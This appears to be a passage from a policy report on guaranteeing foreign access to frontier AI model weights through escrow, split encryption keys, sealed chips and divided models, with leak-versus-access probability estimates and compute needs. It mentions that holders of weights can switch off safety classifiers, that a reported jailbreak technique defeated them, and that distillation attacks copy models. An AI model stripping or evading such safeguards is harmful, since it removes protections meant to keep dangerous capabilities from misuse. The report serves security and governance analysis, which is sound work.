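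A foreign licensee, such as a French company that had already lawfully received the weights and was running them on its own machines for its own staff, would have had a better chance of continuing to use the model. Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic, and continuing to use a model is not obviously an export, re-export or transfer. The company would have needed an export licence to give the weights to a German partner. Lawyers disagree about whether it could have let outside customers use the model.

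In practice the licensee might have given in anyway. The Commerce Department could have sent it its own letter or threatened to stop American companies from supplying it with chips. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran to protect their American business, even though EU law forbids them to comply with some of those sanctions. A public body that sells nothing in the United States would be harder to pressure, though it might still need American chips.

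Escrow would have been weaker. Nobody uses the weights while the escrow agent holds them, so releasing them to a hospital or a cloud company would give them a new user, which the June order forbade without a licence. An American order could therefore block the release just when it was needed. An agent that released the weights anyway would risk penalties, and so would the recipient, because US rules also forbid knowingly using an illegally transferred item.

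Escrow would probably have failed in June anyway because of timing. Fable 5 was three days old when the order arrived, so a deposit updated once a month would most likely have held an older Claude model, which customers could still use. The agreement would also have had to release the weights very soon after customers lost access. With a 30-day wait, the order would have ended before the release, and even a two-week wait would have left only a few days to get the model running before the order ended.

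The agent would also have had to decide whether the agreement was meant to cover this kind of cut-off. The US government seemed worried about a dangerous flaw, but it gave no details. A European custodian could reasonably have refused to release a powerful hacking tool until someone explained the problem.

Published weights are the only ones the order could not have affected. Freely available material is generally outside US export rules, and people who have already downloaded a model can keep running it. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, though controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". For example, the United States could restrict the chips needed to run a large model.

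Countries that fear another cut-off may therefore turn to open models, even if these lag somewhat behind the best closed ones. RUSI expects this and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Switching protects a country from an American order, but the country gets a different model from the closed one it would lose, and it depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish new ones.

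### Why the developer and Washington would object

Besides the added risk of theft, Anthropic would have reason to worry about even an honest custodian, because much of what makes Fable 5 safer than Mythos 5 is not in the weights. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, read the conversation and block dangerous requests, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machines can switch off both safeguards, and would then have something close to Mythos 5.

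In the June repair, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Because Anthropic controlled the service, it could give every customer the new version at once. A foreign licensee would have had to install the classifier itself, and might have delayed because the new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

If a copy of the weights were held in another country, the US government would lose the ability to withdraw a model after its release. Lutnick let some partners use Mythos 5 again after his department had assessed the "diversion risks", meaning the danger that the model would end up with the wrong people. A department that worries about approved American firms would worry more about a foreign vault. The government would also lose leverage. By the time the order ended, Anthropic had promised it earlier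 access to new models, quicker warnings about jailbreaks and more staff for joint research. Anthropic might have promised some of this anyway, but the government was in a strong position to ask because it could switch off the company's best product.

The misuse argument is the hardest to answer, at least for a model like Mythos 5, which many governments would want under close supervision whoever held it. The argument would be more convincing as a reason for the June order if Fable 5 had done something that other models could not. The leverage that helps the US government correct a careless developer also worries its allies, who cannot predict how the government will use it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports similar concern among developers and their customers.

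### Proposals for guaranteed access

A 2025 proposal would transfer weights to licensed bodies in partner states. Such a body would be in the same position as a foreign licensee, but with official approval. If Washington had licensed the transfer in advance, the body could run the model without breaking US law, and an American order to the developer would not stop it. The licence would presumably set conditions on security and permitted users. It would also need to specify whether the United States could revoke it, because a partner whose licence Washington could cancel by letter would be little safer than Anthropic's customers were in June.

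Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, suggests that countries trade data centres for access. AI companies need a lot of computing power, and a country with spare land and electricity can provide it. Once the data centres are running, the developer would not want to lose them, which would give the host leverage over it, as the French gold in New York gave Belgium leverage over France. But the June order came from the US government, which might care less about the developer's losses. The host would at least have machines on its territory that could run a copy of the model.

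A proposal from Uppsala in August 2026 would have mid-sized economies develop a model jointly. They would own the weights, as Germany owns its gold bars, and each could keep a copy without asking an American company. They would still need chips, and they would have to keep paying to train new models to keep up. Some governments and companies are trying versions of this on their own. RUSI describes an EU package meant to build up European AI infrastructure and a British group, including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such efforts will bring full independence.

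Patell and Guest discussed placing weights in escrow between states in February 2026, but as a sign of restraint rather than a guarantee of access. The two purposes call for different arrangements. A state that deposits a model to show restraint has to convince others that it has not kept a working copy, which is very hard to prove about a file. A developer that deposits a model to guarantee access can openly keep its own copy, but has to convince others that the deposited copy is complete and that the escrow agent will release it. An escrow agreement designed for restraint would also make release deliberately difficult, while customers who had lost access would want it to be quick.

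Nobody seems to have published a plan that names several countries to hold copies of one company's weights. The European Commission and ENISA are working on a more modest plan for "structured access" to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them, due by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. That would give European officials a safer place to examine an American model, but it would not by itself give them a copy that keeps working after an order like the one in June.

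## Whole copies or split keys: how the risks of spreading weights add up

A government that wanted a model like Fable 5 to survive another order like the one in June might ask the developer to leave copies in several countries. Unlike a central bank, which has the same amount of gold after spreading it among custodians, the developer would be making more complete copies, and a thief could get the whole model by stealing any one of them.

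### Dividing gold and copying weights

Suppose a central bank puts a third of its gold in each of three vaults, and each vault has an independent 2% chance of losing everything in it. The chance that at least one vault fails is 5.9%, but if only one fails, the bank loses a third of its gold, which it can bear. The chance of losing all the gold, which the bank could not bear, is 0.0008%, compared with 2% if one vault held everything. The average loss is 2% of the gold either way.

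If the same three custodians each hold a complete copy of a model's weights, and each has a 2% chance of a leak, then 5.9% is the chance that an outsider gets the whole model. After a leak, the developer couldn't make the weights secret again, and nobody could make up for the loss as France did for Belgium. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that a thief could also remove a model's safeguards with fairly little extra training and pass on the unrestricted version.

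Copying preserves access better than dividing does. If two of three vaults refuse to release a central bank's gold, the bank can use only a third of its reserve, whereas if two of three custodians of weights refuse, the third can still supply the whole model.

### How much each extra copy helps

Let *d* be the chance that a custodian refuses when someone entitled to the weights asks for them, and *l* the chance that its copy leaks. If the custodians behave independently, then with *n* whole copies:

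- access fails only if all of them refuse, which has probability *d*^*n*;
- at least one copy leaks with probability 1 − (1 − *l*)^*n*.

If *d* = 10% and *l* = 2%, one copy gives a 10% chance of failed access and a 2% chance of a leak. With three copies, the chance of failed access falls to 0.1%, but the chance of a leak rises to 5.9%. The values of *d* and *l* are illustrative, since nobody has run such an arrangement long enough to measure either.

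Most of the benefit comes from the second copy, which cuts the chance of failed access by nine percentage points and adds about two points of leak risk. The third cuts the chance of failed access by only 0.9 points and adds about two more points of leak risk. So a third copy is worth having only if losing access would be more than twice as bad as a leak.

Even that comparison overstates the value of extra copies, because a refusal does harm only if a cut-off happens and somebody needs the deposited model, whereas a copy can leak at any time. If the chance of a cut-off is one in five, the second copy prevents a loss of access in about 1.8% of cases instead of 9%, but its leak risk is still about 2%. A country that thinks a cut-off is unlikely should therefore want very few whole copies, or none.

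### Splitting the key instead

The developer can avoid much of this trade-off by encrypting the weights. It can then store copies in as many places as it likes, because a stolen copy is useless without the key. But someone has to hold the key, and giving whole copies of it to several custodians raises the same problem again.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, points out that a key kept in one well-guarded place can be lost in a single accident, while copies in several places are easier to steal. A threshold scheme divides the key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it and fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. Doing this with ordinary locks is impractical. If eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

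Shamir's solution relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*, which starts at the key when *x* = 0. Each custodian gets one point on the line as its share:

| Custodian | *x* | Share (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
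| First | 1 | 11 |
| Second | 2 | 15 |
| Third | 3 | 19 |

Together, the first and third custodians can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, so its slope is 4. They then go back one step from *x* = 1, subtracting 4 from 11 to get the key, 7. The first custodian alone knows only that the line passes through 11 at *x* = 1, and such a line could have any value at *x* = 0.

With ordinary arithmetic, one share would reveal a little about the key. For example, if the first custodian knew the slope was positive, it could rule out every key above 11. Shamir therefore does the arithmetic as if on a clock with a prime number of hours, larger than both the key and the number of custodians. On a 17-hour clock, the third custodian's 19 becomes 2, and all 17 possible keys are equally likely to anyone with a single share. To require three custodians instead of two, the developer replaces the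 line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

A share is no longer than the key, so a custodian only has to guard a short number, while the terabytes of encrypted weights can be stored anywhere. The developer can also issue new shares of the same key by drawing a new line from the same starting point. A thief who stole one share before the change and another after it could not combine them. But the custodians must destroy their old shares, because any two who kept theirs could still rebuild the key.

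With a 2-of-3 scheme, access fails if at least two custodians refuse. With the same inputs as before, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Assuming a thief already has the encrypted weights, the model leaks if at least two custodians lose their shares, which has probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%. The table also gives results for a 3-of-5 scheme, and its last column adds a 5% chance that all the custodians refuse together.

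| Arrangement | Access fails | Model leaks | Access fails, with a 5% chance of joint refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole copy | 10% | 2% | 14.5% |
| Three whole copies | 0.1% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Key split 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.12% | 7.7% |
| Key split 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.008% | 5.8% |

The 2-of-3 scheme is less likely than a single whole copy to fail when needed, and also less likely to leak. Compared with three whole copies, it is 28 times as likely to fail when needed but about 50 times less likely to leak. A 3-of-5 scheme reduces both risks further.

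### When custodians fail together

These results depend heavily on the assumption that custodians act independently, which Russia's did not in 2022. If there is a 5% chance that all custodians refuse together, adding custodians cannot bring the chance of failed access below 5%. Access then fails 5.1% of the time with three whole copies and 5.8% with a 3-of-5 key, so whole copies lose most of their advantage in access but are still much more likely to leak. If joint refusal is the main danger, choosing a split key over whole copies reduces the depositor's chance of access very little.

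Leaks can have a common cause too, such as a flaw in software that all the custodians use. If there is a 1% chance that every custodian loses its share at once, the leak risk of the 2-of-3 scheme rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and that of the 3-of-5 scheme rises from almost nothing to 1%. Both are still safer than three whole copies, at 6.8%, but most of their remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. A developer would therefore reduce the risk more by making the custodians use different equipment than by adding a sixth custodian.

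Applying the simple formula to a published plan for a joint AI project shows how misleading it can be. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that nine founding states build AI able to do nearly all economically useful work. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, "if technically feasible", and decryption would need the agreement of two-thirds of them. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project's data centres and keeping the result. With the same illustrative inputs, the formula gives a 6-of-9 scheme a 0.8% chance of failure and about a 1 in 200 million chance of a leak. The real chance of a leak is far higher, because the founders are the United States and eight of its allies, and several of them could make the same mistake or give in to the same pressure.

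A government that can give orders to enough of the custodians can obtain the weights without stealing them. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), He, Shan and colleagues describe a Chinese system that divides the information linking an AI agent to its owner between two state agencies. They concede that a state able to compel both agencies can combine the halves, and that threshold schemes have the same weakness when all the holders are in one jurisdiction. But they note that orders to two separate agencies at least leave a procedural record, which a purely cryptographic split may not.

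A government that can compel at least *k* custodians can rebuild the key, and one that can compel more than *n* − *k* can block a release. In a 3-of-5 scheme, no government should therefore have power over more than two custodians, and in a 2-of-3 scheme, over more than one. The count should include custodians a government can pressure through their business, as well as those located in its territory. For example, three European companies that all need American chips might all count as being under US influence.

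### Early release and the rebuilt key

In a threshold scheme, any *k* custodians can rebuild the key whenever they like, whether or not the release is justified. They might do so because foreign users have lost access, or because their governments want a free copy of a valuable model. Shamir recommends the method for "mutually suspicious" people with conflicting interests. Custodians who distrust each other are less likely to conspire, but they may also be slower to agree in an emergency. A higher threshold makes collusion harder but lets a smaller minority block a release.

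It is also unclear whether the US export exemption for encrypted storage abroad would still apply. One custodian with one share doesn't have the means to decrypt the weights, but the government could argue that three custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme together do.

The threshold scheme protects the weights in storage, but only until the custodians rebuild the key so that somebody can use the model. Whoever receives the key can decrypt the weights and copy them. If two hospitals or cloud companies each receive it, and each has a 2% chance of a leak, the total risk is back to about 4%.

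Shamir's example points to a possible solution. A company gives each executive a card with one share of its signature key, and a machine signs cheques when given any three cards. The machine rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key, and no executive ever sees the key. A machine for AI weights would have to do the same with a trillion numbers, and keep the decrypted weights hidden for as long as the model was running.

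### Weights that only chosen chips can decrypt

If a chip carries its own secret key, the developer can encrypt the weights so that only that chip can decrypt them, and a thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this as a way of knowing where a model runs. They warn that someone with physical access could probably extract the key unless the maker hardened the chip substantially. This is a serious risk with a foreign custodian, who would have physical access for years.

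A weaker version is already on sale in Nvidia's H100, which can decrypt weights inside an area of the chip closed off from the rest of the computer. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares this to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and music. According to Gekker and colleagues, even the most advanced systems of this kind rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The designers did not build these systems to withstand a long attack by a powerful state.

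Gekker and colleagues therefore propose a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the computing inside and releases only the model's answers. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states will take another 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Companies that hope to sell such devices have an incentive to give optimistic estimates, so a depositor should plan on the later dates.

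The more sealed devices there are, the more chances an attacker has. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that an attacker may have to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. In that case, the formula for whole copies also applies to chips. If each of 1,000 chips has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking the weights, the total risk is about 1%.

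It also matters who controls the chips. Gekker and colleagues note that in today's systems, the company that made the hardware normally manages the keys. If that company is American, the US government might be able to order it to stop a model deposited in Europe. The sealed chip would then protect the weights from theft but expose users to the same kind of cut-off as in June 2026.

Aarne and Petrie suggest how two rival groups of countries could share a device without trusting each other's engineers. Every instruction would pass through two security processors, one from each side, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The two sides could also build nested protective casings. Aarne and Petrie expect the extra cost to be tolerable, perhaps 10% of the price of the AI chip instead of 5%. This design reduces the risk of a leak but makes access less reliable, because a device that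 locks whenever the two processors disagree is easier to disable.

The most drastic option is to build the weights into the chip. The company Taalas makes chips that each run a single model, at about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of an ordinary AI chip, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*. A box of these chips would be the closest thing to a box of gold bars, because a custodian could count them and could not copy them as easily as a file. However, a state laboratory might be able to read the weights out of the circuits, and the developer could not correct or update the model after manufacture.

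### A model divided between data centres

The developer could instead make sure that no custodian ever had the whole model. An AI model processes text in a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which one data centre does a small but essential part of the work, such as running a single layer, and other data centres do the rest. In 2024 they rated its feasibility as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop.

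Splitting a model between two data centres makes it harder to steal but easier to lose access to. If each holds half, a thief has to steal from both, which has a probability of 0.04% with the same inputs as before. But either data centre can refuse access, so access fails 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as with a single whole copy. Either can also refuse at any time, because both must cooperate on every request. Custodians of a split key, by contrast, can't take the key back once they have rebuilt it.

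The developer could reduce this problem by giving each half to two data centres, four in all. Access would then fail about 2% of the time, and the whole model would have about a 0.16% chance of leaking. Both figures are close to those for a 2-of-3 key, and the protection would continue while the model was in use. However, the service would be slower, because the data centres would have to exchange intermediate results for every word.

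How safe the missing part would be depends on how much training someone would need to recreate it. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition and game-playing models and erased one layer from each. They then measured how much retraining restored the original performance, as a fraction of the original training. The attacker had the rest of the model, plus all the training data or the game itself. The type and position of the missing part mattered more than its size, which had little effect, and the game-playing models were harder to repair.

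They stress that faster ways of retraining probably exist, so their results show the most an attacker would need. They also tested models much smaller than today's. Even so, retraining may cost too little to deter anyone. If a model cost $500 million to train and an attacker could restore the missing layer for 1% of that, the attack would cost $5 million.

A stronger method divides every weight into shares, much as Shamir's method divides a key. In secure multi-party computation, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as a possible approach, the custodians calculate with their shares and combine only the final answer, so the full weights never exist in one place. Martic and colleagues estimated in 2018 that this takes more than 24 times the normal computation, plus more than 16 bytes of communication for each multiplication. At that rate, running a model that uses a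 trillion weights for each word would mean sending at least 16 terabytes between countries per word. Methods may have improved since then, but they would have to improve enormously to make this practical.

### How well anyone can protect weights now

The 2% leak risk in the calculations could be much too low or too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy would leave no evidence of a theft. The report also found that current security may not be enough against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, but others have made no public promises. Some security improvements, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years.

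Fireworks AI, an American start-up that holds other companies' models, noticed on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It told customers that it had found no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. On 24 October attackers got into its development machines through a breach at a cloud supplier, and in November the company disclosed that they had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). Incomplete weights are much less useful than a whole model, but a breach at a supplier that several custodians share could defeat a threshold scheme.

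Depositing copies abroad adds to a risk that the developer already runs. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how developers serve their models from rented chips and shared data centres in many locations, so the weights are already in more than one place. Suppose the developer's own copies have a 10% chance of leaking, and each of three foreign custodians has a 2% chance of leaking what it holds. Giving the custodians whole copies would raise the total risk to 15.3%, while giving them a 2-of-3 split key would raise it to only 10.1%. A developer that objects to the split key because of theft should first explain why its own servers are safe enough.

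The strictest security rules would allow several copies but make them awkward to manage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires each protected group of machines with access to the weights to be in a single building. A developer may have several such groups but must not network them directly, and must send large transfers between them on encrypted disks under guard. Someone would have to carry each new version of a model to every custodian, much as central banks ship gold.

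Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to keep track of a model is to confine its weights to a few closely monitored places, though even this would take an estimated one to five years. They are concerned with enforcing treaties rather than guaranteeing access. Their advice would still allow a deposit with two or three very secure custodians, but it is a strong reason not to use a dozen ordinary ones.

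None of these methods stops someone from using a model to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies said that six Chinese AI companies had done this on a large scale with leading American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A custodian that opened a deposited model to the public would therefore have to watch for suspicious patterns in users' questions, even if the weights never left a sealed chip.

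## Keeping a deposited copy usable: checks, updates and computing power

A custodian can keep its copy of the weights safe and release it on time, and users may still get nothing from it. The file might contain the wrong model, a better model might be free to download, or the custodian might not have the computers to run it.

### Checking that the file is the right model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer can therefore give the custodian the hash with the file, and the custodian can recompute it at any time to check that the file hasn't changed. Such checks are routine for open models. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation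 and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes software that runs this kind of check automatically when it downloads a model with a trillion weights.

A custodian could report last year's hash without reading the file, just as a gold custodian could repeat an old figure. The developer can prevent this by choosing a new random number each year and asking for the hash of the file and the number together. The developer can compute the correct hash from its own copy, and the custodian can match it only if it still has the file.

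However, a hash identifies a file without showing which model it contains. If the developer deposited a weaker model, by mistake or to protect its best one, and supplied that model's hash, the check would still succeed. So the custodian also needs to run the copy on agreed prompts and compare its answers with the live service's.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies a similar problem, in which a customer buys access to a model and wants to know whether the company has substituted a smaller model, a retrained version or one from another family. A custodian is in a better position than this customer because it has a complete set of weights and can see every calculation its copy makes.

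Comparing answers is difficult because a model normally chooses its words partly at random, so two runs of the same weights can give different text. *DiFR* (2025) handles this by fixing everything that affects the answer, including the random number generator's starting point. The verifier then recalculates the answer with a trusted copy and scores each token. Computers can round numbers differently, so small differences remain, and the verifier has to judge whether the mismatches are too large for rounding to explain. For a deposit, the developer would have to tell the custodian which settings the live service had used.

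A dishonest developer could still pass a test if it knew the prompts in advance. Its live service could answer those prompts with the deposited model and all others with a better one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns about this kind of rerouting and adds that some other tests need far too many queries. The custodian should therefore send ordinary questions from ordinary customer accounts, and ask for the settings only after it has the answers.

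*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that would be harder to cheat. The company running the model supplies a record of its internal calculations. The client picks a number near the end of the calculation and uses the weights to check that it follows from the numbers that fed into it. The client then picks one of those input numbers at random and repeats the check, working back until it reaches the original question. Checking scattered numbers would not work, because most of the early steps could be correct even if the final answer was false. If the custodian asked for the record after receiving an answer, a developer that had used a different model would struggle to make the deposited weights lead to that answer.

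Even an honest developer might fail an output test. A live service often includes hidden instructions and separate safety systems, so its answers can differ from those of the bare model. The developer would have to switch these off for the test or deposit them too.

Testing also conflicts with encryption. A custodian with one share of a split key can't run the model, and rebuilding the key for every test would expose the weights each time. It would be safer for an independent tester to run the model at the developer's site, watch the developer encrypt the same file, confirm that the key decrypts it and record the encrypted file's hash. The custodians would then only have to check their copies against that hash.

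No check can prove that a custodian hasn't made another copy. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the file's hash and the model's answers are the same whether the custodian has one copy or ten. Inspectors can examine the machines they know about, but not a hidden disk. The developer could give each custodian very slightly different weights, so that a leaked file could be traced to its source, though a thief might be able to obscure the differences with further training. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key gives more protection than marking the copies.

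### How quickly a deposited model falls behind

Like gold, a deposited model doesn't deteriorate with age, whereas an old copy of Estonia's business register becomes less useful. But the model's users will want to know whether they could have had an equally good one for free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long freely downloadable models take to match the scores of the best closed models on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind.

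A copy of Fable 5.1 deposited at its launch on 1 September would have lost its advantage on this index by 4 November, 64 days later, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Kimi also scored higher than Fable 5, which had launched less than five months earlier.

Three months is probably too short an estimate for many uses. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months on its own general index in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on a public test's questions, even unintentionally.

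Amazon (2026) found a similar contrast when it tested Ergo against other models. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses, kept out of Ergo's training data, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon wanted Ergo to look good, which makes the large lead of a rival's closed model more believable. But Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models on Amazon's own tasks, including Opus 4.8 at 40.8, so a custodian that still had Opus 4.8 could have done better on them by downloading Ergo.

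A government should store the best open model in any case, because this costs very little and needs nobody's permission. The value of a deposit is then its lead over the open model, which depends on how often the developer updates the deposit. If open models trail by three months and progress is steady, a new deposit starts three months ahead and loses that lead over the next three months. The table gives the average lead over time for gaps of three and nine months, counting the lead as zero once the open model has caught up.

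| New deposit every | Average lead if open models trail by 3 months | Average lead if they trail by 9 months | Deliveries a year to three custodians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.4 months | 3.4 months | 3 |
| 6 months | 0.8 months | 6 months | 6 |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 7.5 months | 12 |
| 1 month | 2.5 months | 8.5 months | 36 |

More frequent deposits give thieves more opportunities. If each delivery had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the weights, quarterly deposits with three custodians would add a risk of about 1.2% a year, and monthly deposits about 3.5%. Sending only encrypted files would reduce the risk in transit, but every new model needs a new output test, which requires someone to run the unencrypted weights.

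Frequent updates also mean that the custodians always have the newest model, which is the one most worth stealing. Once anyone can download an equivalent model, a leak does much less harm, but by then the deposit is also less useful.

Quarterly deposits seem a reasonable compromise. Compared with yearly deposits, they add about one month of average lead if the gap is three months, and about four months if the gap is nine. Monthly deposits would add only one more month in either case and triple the number of deliveries. A quarterly schedule would also roughly match the pace of new releases, since Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5.

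### When an old copy is good enough

An old copy is fine for work that an old model does well. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive automation tasks, where being a few months behind matters little. A ministry that uses AI to sort letters or fill in forms could probably use last year's model with no noticeable difference.

An old copy is sometimes better than a newer free model. Suppose a hospital has spent months checking how one model summarises patient records. If it lost access to that model, a deposited copy would let it carry on, while a different model would require new tests and perhaps new software. A custodian should therefore keep versions that important customers still use, even after a better one arrives.

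Cybersecurity is the clearest case where a lag does harm, because attackers can use newer models. Open models are catching up with closed ones here too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. A defender with a year-old copy could face attackers who had downloaded a better model for free.

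### What it takes to run one copy

Model weights are useful only with enough computing power nearby, much as gold is more useful near a market. To run at a practical speed, a model needs its weights in the fast memory of AI chips. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists chips with 141 and 288 gigabytes of memory, which match Nvidia's H200 and newer B300. Eight H200s or four B300s would have just enough memory to hold these weights. At 700 watts for each H200 and 1,400 for each B300, either set would draw about 5.6 kilowatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the machine.

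A working service needs more memory than the weights alone take up, because the chips must also store the text the model is processing. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* recommends 1.2 terabytes for a French model with a trillion weights, slightly more than eight H200s provide. For another model of that size, vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* lists 16 H200s for long texts.

A custodian with fewer chips can store each weight in half a byte, but the model loses some quality. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from Bulgaria's supercomputing centre, Discoverer, explains how to run a compressed model of 594 gigabytes on a single machine with eight H200s. Spheron, which rents out chips, estimates that this kind of compression lowers quality on reasoning tasks by 3–5% for a somewhat smaller model.

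The deposited model might be much larger than a trillion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion and barely fits on one machine with eight B300 chips, even though Moonshot compressed most of its weights (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). If the model runs on older H200 chips, NVIDIA recommends using 32. Hyperstack, another rental company, runs Kimi K3 on 32 of the still older H100s for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, which a government could easily afford for one running copy.

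### Serving a whole country

Serving everyone who had lost access would take far more machines. As a rough guide to the scale, users in China consumed more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). That is about 350,000 for each person in the country, including those who never use AI directly.

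Spheron estimates that a machine with eight H200s can produce about 2,500 tokens a second with a model of 675 billion weights. At that rate, one machine could meet the average demand of about 600 people, and a country of ten million would need more than 130,000 chips. That chip count is too high, because Spheron assumes a lightly loaded machine, and the Chinese total probably includes many tokens that users send to the model, which take less computing to process than the ones it writes.

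China's total capacity suggests a lower number. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that the country had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of June (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). A proportional share for ten million people would be about 16 exaflops, or roughly 16,000 H200s drawing 11 megawatts. Some of China's chips train new models instead of serving users, so the service alone might need fewer. But a large American model could need more computing per token than the models most Chinese users choose.

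Demand is also growing fast. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026) reports that China's daily token use nearly quadrupled in the six months to June. A custodian that bought enough machines for this year's users could therefore fall well short next year.

A country preparing for a cut-off could plan to keep AI running only for hospitals, utilities and the main ministries. If these users accounted for 1% of demand, 160 H200s might be enough, or 20 machines with eight chips each. The deposit agreement should name the priority users, because choosing them during a crisis would waste time.

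### Software and staff

A custodian needs more than the weights. Before the release of Kimi K3, the cloud company Northflank listed the other things it required: a licence, the configuration files, the tokenizer (which converts text into tokens), compatible serving software and Moonshot's instructions. Trying to run the model on the custodian's own machines would reveal whether the developer had forgotten any of the technical files, but the hash check would not.

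The serving software can be the hardest part to replace. vLLM is a widely used free program for running models, and its developers had to redesign part of its memory management for Kimi K3's unusual structure. They supported the model on the day Moonshot released the weights, but at first users could run it in vLLM only through prepackaged software with several unfinished components. Engineers seeing a closed model's weights for the first time during a cut-off would have a much harder job, so the model's developer should deposit its own serving software too.

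vLLM raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second by adding a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check. A deposit without this helper would still work, but each user would wait about three times as long.

Software written for one kind of chip may run badly on another. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, so it is unclear how easily others can run the model. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI, and both design their own chips. A European custodian with Nvidia machines should find out before a crisis whether Anthropic's software runs on them.

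The custodian also needs engineers who can replace broken equipment and repair the service at any hour. They would learn most by running the copy for a few real users every day, but this would leave unencrypted weights on working machines all year. They could practise more safely with an open model of similar size and run the deposited one only in occasional drills.

### Which countries have the machines

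The United States has 77.6% of the world's AI computing power and China 10.8%, according to Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*. These shares are approximate because they are based on Epoch AI's data on 482 groups of machines with known locations. The rest of the world has less than 12%, which is still plenty to run a few copies.

A custodian should count as available only the chips that it or its government controls, because who owns the chips matters as much as where they are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their machines in Germany or Ireland add to those countries' totals but might be unavailable if the US government ordered the companies to cut off access.

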